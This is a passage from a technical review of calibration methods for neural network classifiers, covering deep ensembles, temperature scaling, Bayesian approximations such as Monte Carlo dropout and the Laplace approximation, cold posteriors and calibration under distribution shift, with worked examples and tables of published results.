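
The ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average of its members' confidence, because each member assigns its highest probability to the class it predicts.

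### How the gains change with the number of networks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested different values of M, the number of networks averaged, on ImageNet using Inception, a convolutional network. The Brier scores below are sums over the 1,000 classes.

| Networks | Error rate | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
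| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Adding the second network lowered the log loss by 0.092, while adding the last five lowered it by only 0.020 in total. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) uses an identity that explains why. On every input, the ensemble's Brier score equals the average Brier score of its members minus the variance of their probabilities. For M networks from the same training procedure, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M) times the value it approaches as M grows. Two networks therefore bring half of the possible gain, five 80% and ten 90%.

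The ImageNet results follow this rule closely. Going from one network to two lowered the Brier score by 0.023, so averaging should lower it by at most about 0.046. The rule predicts scores of 0.280 for five networks and 0.276 for ten, almost exactly the measured values. Even an unlimited number of networks would reach only about 0.271.

Deep ensembles also had lower error rates, log loss and Brier scores than Monte Carlo dropout on two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN. Monte Carlo dropout averages many runs of one network, with random units switched off in each run.

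The lower log loss and Brier score could come mostly from refinement rather than better calibration, because the ensembles were also more accurate and the ImageNet comparison doesn't include ECE.

### Why averaging calibrated networks gives underconfidence

An ensemble that averages the predictions of calibrated networks is usually underconfident. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) explains why. The ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, which equals their average accuracy if they are calibrated. So if the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, its accuracy is higher than its confidence.

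For example, suppose three networks each classify inputs into two equally common classes. Each network always has a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Members' answers | Share of inputs | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.70 | 89.6% |

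If three networks each predict the same class with a confidence of 0.80, their average confidence is also 0.80, even though agreement among three independent networks is much stronger evidence than one network's prediction. In practice, networks share many mistakes, so their agreement adds less evidence than it would if they were independent.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive the size of the effect for two classes. Let p be the predicted probability of one class, and let V be the variance of the members' values of p, averaged over inputs. A calibrated network has a Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p), which is the score that its own probabilities imply. Averaging the members changes both quantities:

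actual Brier score of the ensemble = members' average − V

implied Brier score of the ensemble = members' average + V.

The second line holds because p(1 − p) curves downward, so its value at the average p is higher than the average of its values. The ensemble's Brier score is therefore lower than its probabilities imply, by 2V. In the example, V is 0.038. The members have a Brier score of 0.160 and the ensemble has a score of 0.122, although its probabilities imply 0.198.

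Rahaman and Thiery define a calibrated network as one that gives the true probability for every input, which would make all calibrated members identical. The derivation also holds under the weaker condition that accuracy matches confidence at every confidence level.

The same subtraction of 2V applies when the members are overconfident. It improves their calibration if it roughly cancels their overconfidence, but the method does not ensure that the two amounts match.

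### Whether to calibrate the members or their average

Rahaman and Thiery compared the options for ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100. "Scaled" means corrected by temperature scaling.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
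| Ensemble, then one temperature for the average | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating each member first gave the ensemble a higher ECE than that of a single uncalibrated network. Averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate, gave the ensemble its lowest ECE and log loss. The best temperature for the average was below 1 in all their experiments, which means the ensembles were underconfident even when their members were overconfident.

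Whether the correction is applied before or after averaging may not matter, as long as it is fitted to the ensemble's output. Dividing every member's logits by a common temperature before averaging worked about as well as pool-then-calibrate when that temperature was chosen to minimize the log loss of the average. It left the individual members slightly overconfident.

Wu and Gales also found little difference between correcting each network before averaging and correcting the average, using ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100. For Wide ResNets, the ECE was 3.2% without correction, 1.9% with a separate temperature for each member and 1.8% with one temperature after averaging. Using six temperatures after averaging, each for a different range of confidence, lowered it to 1.2%. For DenseNet-121, the uncorrected ensemble already had an ECE of 1.6%, and one temperature made practically no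 difference.

Adding members can make an uncorrected ensemble less calibrated even as its predictions improve. Rahaman and Thiery show this with networks trained with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Going from one network to fifteen lowered the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432 but raised the ECE from 7.3% to 13.9%. With pool-then-calibrate, using a temperature fitted on only 50 held-out images, fifteen networks had an ECE of 3.2%. In a similar test with 30 networks, the ECE averaged 3.3% over 100 different held-out sets, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, so the result of a correction fitted on so little data depends partly on which images are held out.

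### Mixup and label smoothing in ensembles

Mixup and label smoothing lower the confidence of each network, and averaging the networks lowers it further. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues tested the combination on ensembles of four Wide ResNets in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020). They also tested AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of an image but keeps its original label.

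| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.66% | 0.78% | 82.7% | 2.1% |
| Mixup | 97.11% | 6.15% | 83.90% | 9.42% |
| AugMix | 97.39% | 0.59% | 84.15% | 5.13% |
| Class-adjusted mixup | 96.95% | 1.92% | 83.68% | 5.22% |

Mixup made the ensembles more accurate but multiplied their ECE by between four and eight. Strong label smoothing had a similar effect on ECE. Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix avoids the problem because it does not soften the labels. That fits the CIFAR-10 result, but on CIFAR-100 AugMix more than doubled the ECE of the deep ensemble, so softened labels are probably not the only cause.

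Their own remedy, class-adjusted mixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. It identifies these classes by comparing confidence with accuracy on held-out images after each pass through the training data. In deep ensembles, it removed only part of the error that ordinary mixup added. The harm from ordinary mixup varies with the task. On ImageNet, with a kind of ensemble that needs less computation, mixup raised the ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

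Cooper Stickland and Murray, in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020), trained each ensemble member with a different kind of augmentation and some unaltered images. They report improved calibration and accuracy, so augmentation and ensembles can work together. A developer who wants mixup's accuracy gain can also fit a temperature to the averaged predictions, as Rahaman and Thiery did.

### Fair comparisons between ensembles

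An ensemble can appear better than another method just because its implicit temperature suits the test data. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues therefore argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) that log loss is comparable only after each method's temperature has been optimized. To do this without a separate held-out set, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half and measure the loss on the other. They then swap the halves, and repeat the procedure with five random splits.

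Temperature scaling can reverse the ranking of methods. In one ImageNet experiment, a deep ensemble of ResNet-50 networks was combined with test-time augmentation, which also averages predictions over altered copies of each input. Adding augmentation worsened the log loss before temperature scaling but improved it afterward. Some approximate Bayesian methods that had looked better than ordinary networks also lost most of their lead after scaling.

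In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results, the ensemble still has a lower log loss than a single network after temperature scaling (0.770 against 1.07). But its ECE is higher (3.4% against 2.1%), so its advantage lies in accuracy and refinement. If users only need confidence to match accuracy, one temperature-scaled network is enough and takes much less computation. An ensemble is more useful when it matters which answers get low confidence, because it can separate right answers from wrong ones better than its members do.

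### The cost of an ensemble and cheaper substitutes

Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much memory to store. Training them in parallel on separate machines saves time but not computation. When memory is limited, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, in which a single smaller model learns to imitate the ensemble's output.

In other methods, the members share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors, whose outer product rescales the matrix entry by entry. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Each input still needs a separate prediction from every member. Wen and colleagues tested a four-member BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 and measured an accuracy of 96.2% and an ECE of 1.8%, compared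 with 96.7% and 0.8% for four separate networks.

Snapshot ensembles save several versions of one network during a single training run, and last-layer ensembles duplicate only the final layer. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the gold standard among such methods. They find that these methods give the strongest uncertainty estimates when their members are complete networks that reach different minima of the loss. Ashukha and colleagues found that many popular methods needed to average dozens of predictions to match a deep ensemble of a few networks.

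A single larger network may do as well as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10 and got nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084. The two approaches also tended to improve on the same images, which suggests that the ensemble didn't provide a kind of information that a single network lacks. But equal Brier scores don't guarantee equal calibration. Guo and colleagues found that wider networks were more overconfident, so the larger network may need its own temperature. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles are a practical way to improve predictions. A developer with one good design can train it several times instead of searching for a larger one.

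### Ensembles built on one pretrained network

The experiments above mostly trained all the weights of each member from a random start. Many developers now freeze a large pretrained network and train only a new last layer for their task, so the predictions of an ensemble's members can differ much less. With ordinary weight decay, training a linear last layer is a convex problem with a single best solution, so different random starts lead to the same predictions. The members then have to differ in some other way, such as being trained on different samples of the data. Even so, they share every error in the frozen network's features.

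*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen image encoders, most of them pretrained, on satellite and aerial images. Neither deep ensembles nor temperature scaling could make up for the calibration these models lost on degraded images. This is evidence against relying on ensembles that share a frozen encoder, but it does not settle how well they work on ordinary test images, or how much it would help to fine-tune all of each member's weights separately. Separate fine-tuning would let the members differ more, but it would take most of the computing resources that separate networks need, and every member would still start from the same pretraining.

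## Approximate Bayesian methods

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, although many others may fit the training data almost as well. Bayesian methods aim to average the predictions of all settings that are plausible given the data, giving more influence to the more plausible ones. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of only the few settings its training runs reached. Averaging over uncertain weights addresses one known cause of overconfidence, since Bai and colleagues proved that error in the estimated weights makes even a small linear classifier overconfident.

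The calculation starts from a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that the developer chooses before training. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. After rescaling, the result is the posterior p(w | D), which measures how plausible each setting is given the data. The probability of class y for a new input x is then

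p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Suppose a network's weights had only three possible settings, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that these settings give "cat" a probability of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40 respectively. The Bayesian average is 0.845. Ordinary training would keep only the most probable setting, which gives 0.99. Training on log loss with weight decay amounts to searching for that setting when the prior is a normal distribution.

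If the prior and the network design describe the problem correctly, the Bayesian average is calibrated on average over the problems that the prior describes. But nobody knows the right prior for a deep network's weights, so researchers have to measure calibration as they would for any other method.

### Why the integral needs an approximation

Computing the integral over the weights on a grid of ten values per weight would require 10¹⁰⁰ settings for a network with 100 weights, and deep networks have millions or billions. No formula solves the integral either, because the logits depend on the weights in a complicated way and the plausible settings can lie in many separate regions.

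Practical methods therefore replace the integral with a simpler calculation. Many draw several sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average the resulting predictions. Monte Carlo dropout does this by randomly dropping units from one trained network. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on the trained weights.

### Monte Carlo dropout

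Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training and shrink the weights to compensate. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on after training.

1. Train the network with dropout. For every example, each unit in the chosen layers has a fixed probability, such as 0.5, of outputting zero.
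2. Run the trained network many times on each new input, with a new random choice of units each time.
3. Average the softmax probabilities over these runs.

Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each run uses a random setting of the weights. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout and weight decay approximately fits the distribution of these settings to the Bayesian posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that defines probabilities over functions.

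For example, suppose two units each add 4 to the logit gap between two classes when they are on, and each is on half the time. The usual single run, with the weights halved, gives a gap of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. With dropout left on, the gap is 8, 4, 4 or 0 with equal probability. The average confidence is 0.87, because the run with a gap of 0 lowers it far more than the run with a gap of 8 raises it.

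The size of this correction depends on the dropout rate. If each unit were off only 10% of the time, and the weights changed to keep the average gap at 4, the confidence would be 0.97. In a regression experiment, though, Gal and Ghahramani found that networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty after training.

In "Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation", Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs with dropout active to draw smooth plots, but got reasonable uncertainty estimates from as few as 10. The runs can be done in parallel. They also rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran a LeNet classifier 100 times on each version. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. On some of the images classified as 5, the softmax outputs varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the runs disagreed strongly about an answer that a single run might give with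 high confidence.

An example with a single rotated digit does not test calibration. The method's main quantitative results are for regression, where its log likelihood was better than that of two other Bayesian methods on all ten datasets.

### The Laplace approximation on the last layer

The Laplace approximation can be added to a network that is already trained. The version that takes the least compute treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each input into a list of numbers, called features.

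1. Take the trained last-layer weights as the mean μ of a normal distribution.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss, including the penalty from the prior, curves upward around μ. The inverse of this curvature matrix is the covariance matrix Σ. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the data say little about the weights in that direction, and their variance is large.
3. For a new input with features φ, compute the mean logit m = μ·φ and its variance v = φᵀΣφ.
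4. Compute the probability of the class with logit m from

probability = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The last formula closely approximates the average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution of logits. For a positive m, its value is also the confidence. The table shows the result for m = 4.

| Variance v | √(1 + πv/8) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
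| 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.65 |

The middle column acts as a temperature that varies by input. Temperature scaling would divide all four logits by the same number, but here the divisor grows with the uncertainty about each logit. For the dropout example, with a mean gap of 4 and a variance of 8, the formula gives 0.88, close to the exact average of 0.87.

To see where the differences in variance come from, suppose that all 10,000 training examples have a value of 1 on one feature and 0 on another, and that the network has a confidence of 0.999 on each. An example with confidence p adds p(1 − p) to the curvature for the first feature's weight, so all 10,000 add about 10. A prior variance of 1 adds another 1, which gives this weight a variance of 1/11, or 0.09. The second weight's variance stays at 1 because the data contain no information about it. A new input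 with values of 1 and 0 has v = 0.09 and keeps its confidence of 0.999. An input with values of 1 and 3 has v = 9.1, which lowers its confidence to 0.96. The two inputs have the same logit, so a correction that uses only the logits would give them the same confidence.

With two classes, the formula never changes the sign of the logit, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. Because the divisor is never below 1, the method can correct overconfidence but would make an underconfident network even less confident.

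Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, measured computation times on CIFAR-10. Fitting the last-layer approximation took 23 seconds, and predicting on the test images took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. A version that covers all layers took 151 seconds to make the same predictions. With many classes, even the last layer requires a lot of computation. For 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the covariance matrix would have about two million rows and as many columns, so developers replace it with a combination of two much smaller matrices.

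### Why confidence grows far from the training data

Most of the networks in this field have used ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) used this to prove that confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

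If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters and stays in a region where each class's logit is a linear function of the input. The differences between logits then grow in proportion to the factor, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two of these functions differ by just a constant, which is almost always true of trained networks. Temperature scaling does not prevent this overconfidence, because at a temperature of 2, an input about twice as far away reaches the same confidence.

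The Laplace approximation limits this growth. Multiplying the features by 10 multiplies the mean logit by 10 and the variance by 100, which multiplies the divisor by nearly 10. The table shows this effect for an input whose logit starts at 4.

| Features multiplied by | No correction | Variance starts at 1 | Variance starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.882 |
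| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.883 |

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that for a two-class ReLU network with a normal distribution over its last-layer weights, the confidence far from the data cannot exceed

sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. This bound is always below 1, but it may be so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference. With ‖μ‖ = 4, it is 0.88 for λ = 10 and above 0.999999 for λ = 0.1.

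Their experiments with ten-class networks show both outcomes. The table gives the average confidence on several kinds of input, including random noise with pixel values multiplied by 2,000.

| Training data | Test input | No correction | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary test images | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of house numbers | 62.5% | 54.6% | 45.9% |
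| CIFAR-10 | Multiplied noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% |
| MNIST | Multiplied noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the last-layer approximation lowered confidence on noise images to nearly the minimum of 10%. It had almost no effect on the MNIST network, and Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the variances were too small. The success on CIFAR-10 is also partly due to tuning, because they chose the prior variance partly to produce low confidence on noise images, whereas they fitted the temperature only to ordinary held-out images.

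Real images are never this far from the training data, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. The house numbers are a more realistic test. The Laplace approximation lowered confidence on them but only slightly improved their separation from CIFAR-10 images. The probability that a CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a house number was 95.8% without correction, 96.1% with temperature scaling and 96.4% with the Laplace approximation.

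### Calibration on ordinary test data

The theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary test data. It also doesn't require a Bayesian posterior, since any normal distribution with a positive variance in every direction gives a bound. A larger prior variance lowers confidence both far from the data and on ordinary inputs, where Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it can make the network underconfident. They compared the ECE of the following methods.

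| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.7 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Laplace, last layer | 6.9 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Laplace, all layers, independent weights | 15.5 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Laplace, all layers, correlated weights | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The last-layer approximation had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on two datasets, the same ECE on one, and a higher ECE on the house-number dataset. Treating all the weights as uncertain usually gave a higher ECE, and so worse calibration, than treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

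These values are hard to reconcile with the usual definition of ECE, which weights each bin by its share of the predictions. The uncorrected MNIST network had an average confidence of 99.2%, so it could have an ECE of 6.7% only if it misclassified at least 5.9% of the digits. Networks of this kind usually misclassify about 1%. The calculation may have given too much weight to bins with few predictions, which would also make the ranking of the methods uncertain. The networks are also small by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about large pretrained models.

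### The dispute over cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew weight settings from the posteriors of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent text network on film reviews. They found that the exact Bayesian average predicted worse than a single ordinary network, which weakens the case for pursuing better approximations to it.

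Raising the posterior to the power 1/τ, with τ below 1, and rescaling it can improve the predictions. Papers in this field call τ a temperature and the sharpened distribution a cold posterior, but τ acts on the distribution over weights, not on the logits. If two weight settings have posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then τ = 0.1 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02. Apart from a change to the prior, this is equivalent to counting every training example ten times, which Bayes' rule does not justify.

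For the ResNet, accuracy and log loss were clearly better with τ below 0.1 than with the true posterior at τ = 1. Even τ = 0.0001 beat both the true posterior and a single ordinary network. The Brier score and ECE also improved. For the film reviews, the best values of τ were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues checked whether poor sampling could have produced these results and found no sign of it. On artificial data drawn from the prior, where the Bayesian assumptions hold, τ = 1 was best.

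Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using a sampler that was more exact but needed far more computation. Their sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and uses the full training set at every step. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so they spread the work over 512 specialized processors. Separate runs agreed on most predictions but explored different ranges for some of the weights, which showed that the sampling was still imperfect.

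With τ = 1, these Bayesian networks clearly outperformed both standard training and deep ensembles on ordinary test data, and their ECE was generally low. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of training images), which they did not use. With augmentation, it is unclear how much independent evidence each altered copy of an image provides, so the standard formula for the posterior no longer has a clear meaning.

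Augmentation is probably not the only cause, since the effect also appears with film reviews, where random cropping and mirroring don't apply. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, with data curation alone and with the choice of prior alone. Curation matters because many datasets leave out images with doubtful labels. If an image is included only when five annotators agree on its label, that label is stronger evidence than one person's judgment, so counting it more than once makes some sense. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), however, curation explains only part of the effect, and the conditions that produce it have been hard to identify.

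*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, includes a proof by Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should. On this view, lowering τ is a legitimate way to correct underfitting. But τ must then be tuned on held-out data, much like the temperature in temperature scaling, and the Bayesian average can no longer be assumed to be calibrated without such tuning.

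Izmailov and colleagues found that their Bayesian networks were good at detecting unfamiliar kinds of input but generalized surprisingly poorly under distribution shift. Methods that need less computation than the exact average do not necessarily share this weakness. A closer approximation to the posterior may therefore improve predictions on ordinary data but worsen them on changed inputs.

### Variational training and recent methods

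Variational training learns a distribution over the weights directly. In the common version, every weight has its own mean and variance, so the network has twice as many numbers to learn. Training minimizes

average log loss + β × distance from the prior,

where the average covers random draws of the weights and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the log loss is a sum over all training examples, β = 1 gives the closest approximation to the true posterior that this simple form allows. Practitioners often use much less. Wenzel and colleagues list published values from 1/2 down to 0.00001, which sharpen the distribution in much the same way as a cold posterior.

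This simple form also leaves out much of the posterior, because a normal distribution around one solution cannot represent distant solutions. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched the predictions of the near-exact posterior more closely than standard variational training did. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg likewise report that approximations that require little computation often differ substantially from such reference posteriors.

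Recent work has tried to reduce computation or to make calibration an explicit goal. Variational Bayesian last layers, which Gillis and Trappenberg date to 2024, learn a distribution for the last layer during training and compute the average prediction with a formula, so the network runs only once per input. In *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, Huang, Park and Simeone (2024) note that practical Bayesian averaging does not necessarily improve calibration. They add a penalty for calibration error to the variational loss and test the result on CIFAR-100.

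If the penalty is computed on the training examples, it pushes confidence up once the network classifies them all correctly, as log loss does. Huang and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to compute the penalty on a separate part of the training data.

The method also trains the network to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but this can make it underconfident on ordinary ones. The full version therefore makes no prediction on inputs where it estimates that confidence and accuracy will differ. It gave the best results in the comparison, but only when it rejected enough inputs. A hospital would have to pass the rejected cases to a doctor, so the improvement in calibration has to be weighed against the extra work.

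Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, describes Bayesian learning as a best-effort method whose reliability is only empirical. The thesis contrasts it with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to output a set of possible classes instead of a single class with a confidence score. If later inputs resemble the held-out ones, the set contains the true class at a rate the developer chooses in advance, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the sets may then be too large to be useful.

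## Recalibrated scores when the inputs change

Temperature scaling and every other correction fitted on held-out data assume, as conformal prediction does, that the cases a network is used on come from the same distribution as the held-out cases. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. A new scanner at a hospital or clouds in satellite photographs of fields may cause one.

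### Why a fitted temperature stops being right

A fitted temperature T reflects the gap between confidence and accuracy on one population. Another population usually has a different gap, but T stays the same. The table shows two invented two-class networks, with temperatures fitted on ordinary images. Both are right on 90% of ordinary images and 75% of blurred ones. Network A's two logits differ by 4.4 on ordinary images and 3.3 on blurred ones, while network B's differ by 1.39 and 1.10.

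| Network | T | Images | Accuracy | Confidence before correction | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| A | 2.0 | Blurred | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.63 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.63 | Blurred | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The correction helps network A on blurred images but leaves it overconfident by 9 percentage points, because calibrating it on those images requires a temperature of 3.0. Network B was underconfident on ordinary images and happened to be calibrated on blurred ones. Correcting that underconfidence makes the network overconfident by 10 points on blurred images.

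Calibration can also fail when the network remains as accurate as before on each kind of image. Suppose sharp and blurred images all receive a corrected confidence of 0.90, and the network is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 75% of the blurred ones. If three quarters of the held-out images are sharp, overall accuracy is 90% and the score is calibrated. If the share of sharp images later falls to half, accuracy falls to 85% and the score is too high. Lowering the score to 0.85 would restore calibration for the new mix, but no single function of the score can be calibrated for both mixes, because it would give all these images the same value in either mix.

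A correction remains valid when the inputs change if the accuracy at each score stays the same. This could happen if a hospital received more difficult scans, for example, and the network gave them suitably lower scores. Researchers have to measure whether networks do this.

### The comparison of 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested uncorrected networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and variational training, as well as dropout and variational training on the last layer only. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They fitted all temperatures on unaltered held-out data.

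| Data | Network | Change to the inputs | Temperature scaling under strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet | Rotating or moving the digits | Worse Brier score than nearly every method except no correction |
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 80 combinations of corruption and intensity | Lower ECE than no correction, but usually higher than ensembles and dropout |
| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | The same 80 combinations | The same |
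| Clicks on online ads | Three hidden layers | Replacing category values at random | Worse Brier score than no correction |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. On the two photograph datasets, all the methods had a similarly low ECE when the shift was small. As the corruption became stronger, the ECE of temperature scaling rose considerably, and ensembles did best.

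An ensemble's members may disagree more often on corrupted images, which would lower the ensemble's confidence. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensembles did better only because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in single networks, but this did not improve results under medium or strong shift. Five members gave most of the ensemble's benefit.

The ad-click result is the clearest evidence that recalibration can do harm. Temperature scaling does not change the refinement error when there are two classes, so the worse Brier score must come entirely from worse calibration.

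The ranking of the Bayesian methods varied between datasets. Variational training had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but was the most robust on shifted ones. It was hard to get working on ImageNet. On corrupted photographs, the two last-layer methods did worse than no correction. The comparison did not include the last-layer Laplace approximation.

### Slower decay in newer architectures

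Minderer and colleagues repeated the corruption test on the newer image models of 2021. Calibration still got worse as corruption increased, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. They thought calibration worsened so slowly in some recent families that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

Under strong corruption, the larger models in most families were better calibrated than the smaller ones, especially after temperature scaling. This was the reverse of the effect of size on ordinary images.

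Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data, whereas Minderer and colleagues later found that it largely does. In the later study, models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also went unbeaten on both measures on several sets of naturally different images, including drawings and sculptures of the same classes. The two results are compatible because the first study compared correction methods applied to the same architecture, and the second compared architectures. Ordinary test data can therefore help a developer choose an architecture, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a correction will still work on shifted data.

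### How underconfidence can protect against shift

Hekler and colleagues measured calibration on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. They made 95 of these by applying 19 types of corruption at five severities. The other two are ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images gathered by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

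ECE rose with severity for the older networks (ResNet, Swin Transformer and Vision Transformer), as in earlier studies. It fell for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, even though they made more errors. On ImageNet-V2, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original test images for these three networks, and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

ECE fell for these networks because distribution shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, and here that change cancelled part of their initial underconfidence, as it did for network B. The falling ECE therefore does not mean that the networks detected that the inputs had become harder.

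Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this protection. Hekler and colleagues fitted four corrections on ordinary ImageNet images, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and spline calibration. At severities 4 and 5, all four gave EVA a higher ECE than no correction. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. EVA's ECE also rose on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is only moderate.

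A simple calculation gives the point at which a correction starts to do harm. Let u be accuracy minus confidence on ordinary inputs, and let d be the amount by which a shift raises confidence relative to accuracy. Then, roughly,

error under shift without correction = |d − u|

error under shift after removing u = d.

If a network is overconfident, u is negative, and removing it always reduces the error to d. If the network is underconfident, u is positive, and removing it increases the error once d exceeds u/2. For example, when u = 0.10, the correction reduces the error from 0.07 to 0.03 if d = 0.03, but increases it from 0.02 to 0.08 if d = 0.08. The calculation assumes that the shift has the same effect before and after the correction, which is only approximately true.

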